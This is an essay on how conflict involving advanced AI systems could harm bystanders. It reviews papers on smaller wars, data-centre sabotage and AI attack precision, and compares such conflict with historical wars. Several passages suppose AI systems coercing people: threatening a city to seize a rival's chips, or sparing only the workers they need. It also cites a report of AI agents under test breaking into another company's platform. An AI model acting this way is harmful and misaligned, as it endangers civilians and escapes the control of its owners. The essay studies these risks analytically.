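Bystanders could also suffer in wars that the strongest powers do not fight directly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) questions the common assumption that civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving weaker states pose much less catastrophic risk than wars between great powers. The paper examines three dangers.

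- **War between great powers.** They judged that smaller wars are likely to raise this risk as AI improves. Rival powers may back opposite sides, false information makes a crisis harder to read, and armies use the battlefield to test AI weapons that their rivals then want too.
- **Terrorism.** They thought that smaller wars probably increase the expected harm, partly because fighters take what they learn elsewhere. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, although what has spread from war zones so far is human skill rather than AI.
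- **Loss of control over an AI system.** A government that is short of time and staff may hand decisions to a system it has barely tested. They found this plausible but much more speculative.

They conclude that researchers should not assume a large gap in risk between small and great power wars. They cannot say how large the gap is because they did not estimate the risk from great power war. They judge whether each danger would rise, but not by how much, and all their judgements depend on weaker states or armed groups obtaining very capable AI.

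The paper also argues that Cold War proxy wars never became wars between great powers because governments managed them carefully and had hours to make decisions. (American and Chinese troops did fight each other in Korea.) AI could shorten that time. The paper treats the direct harm from smaller wars as well established and does not examine it, but that harm may matter most to bystanders.

### Keeping data centres away from cities

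In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens to dominate them, and think the fear of sabotage will deter such projects. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state might begin with spying and secret sabotage, then openly attack data centres or their power plants with malware, then bomb them, and finally attack other targets. The paper proposes some ways to limit the damage.

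"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state could not reliably protect its data centres. Nothing can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build. The paper therefore recommends building large data centres in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. It also favours cyberattacks over bombs, and calls for inspections to help states tell dangerous projects from data centres that only run everyday services.

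Distance from a data centre would protect people from a bomb that fell on or near it. It would give less protection to people who depended on the same power plant, and none to customers who needed the data centre's services. Malware can cross any distance. Distance would not fully protect people from attacks on missile silos either, because nuclear strikes on them could send fallout over towns hundreds of kilometres away.

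Separate power stations and networks would help more than distance alone. The city would then keep its electricity even if an attack destroyed the data centre's supply. But an AI system with its own power would lose less if the city's supply failed, so it would have one less reason to keep that supply out of the fighting.

Hendrycks and his colleagues also write about states that hold one another back before anyone has built a superintelligence. Their proposals would have to be in place before AI systems became powers in their own right, and the systems would then need some reason to respect them.

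### Reasons to expect less harm

AI attacks might be much more precise than bombs. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* suggests that an advanced system could be "surgical" in choosing which computers to attack. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, supports this view. It infected computers in many countries but did little harm to most of them, because its makers wrote it to act only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment.

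Precision could also make attacks more common. The same essay points out that a leader who would hesitate to use a nuclear weapon might not hesitate to use an AI system, and that people may start a war believing it will stay in cyberspace. If each attack harmed a tenth as many bystanders but attacks were twenty times as frequent, the total harm would double. A precise attack can also harm many people if its target is something they need, like the boats of coastal Bengal.

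Another hope is that some of the systems would defend people. An aligned system could repair flaws in hospital computers, restore power or help develop a vaccine. It might also refuse to use weapons that would spread. But its concern for people would give its rivals a reason to threaten them. An AI system that wanted its rival's chips could threaten a city, as Britain threatened Copenhagen to get the Danish fleet. Any harm to the people there would then be deliberate rather than collateral. The aligned system would do better if it could protect the city or convince its rivals that it would never give in to threats, but either might be difficult.

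The comparison with bystanders also changes if people still own and control the machines. Owners need food, water and electricity, so they would share some of the losses and have more reason to settle. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Hammond and colleagues add that aligning each system with its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests clash. People in countries without powerful AI would then be in much the same position as colonial subjects in the world wars, with no say in how the owners used their machines.

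Owners may also lose control of their AI systems during the contest. A commenter on *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argued that a system might stay aligned only while its operators limited its power, and that a race would push them to raise the limit. In July 2026, AI agents under test at one company broke into another company's platform, according to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), although this was not a conflict among AI powers.

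### How AI systems differ from armies

The armies of the Thirty Years' War carried plague from town to town and ate or burned the harvest. AI systems do not eat or carry infections, so they would not kill people in the same way. This seriously weakens the analogy, because infectious disease accounts for nearly three quarters of Outram's reports of mass mortality.

Disease could spread if a conflict among AI systems destroyed water and sewage systems or drove people into crowded shelters. Yemen had about a million suspected cases of cholera in 2017, after war had badly damaged its water and sewage systems. But both cholera and plague are now treatable, so the death toll would depend on whether clinics still had supplies. Hunger and the failure of basic services are therefore a better guide to the danger than plague.

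The harm would also depend on how long the conflict lasted. Armies did the most damage where they stayed for months or kept coming back. Two AI systems might settle a fight in an afternoon, and engineers could then restore electricity before anyone went hungry. They might also fight for years in many places at once, since software can run on computers around the world. Even in Germany's worst years, some districts escaped the soldiers for a time, but a conflict over a worldwide network might spare fewer places.

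Armies had a reason to spare civilians that AI systems might lack. An army needed peasants to grow its food, so a commander who expected to stay had reason to keep them alive and working. This protected the peasants only weakly, as the ruined villages of Hesse-Kassel show. An AI system that could run its own mines, factories and power stations with robots would not need human labor, so it would not have this reason to spare people.

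Today's AI systems still rely on people to make chips, maintain power stations and repair data centres, so a system that ruined everyone would soon fail too. But it would not need everyone, so it could keep the towns of its chip makers and engineers supplied while other places went without power or food, much as British officials fed Calcutta first in 1943.
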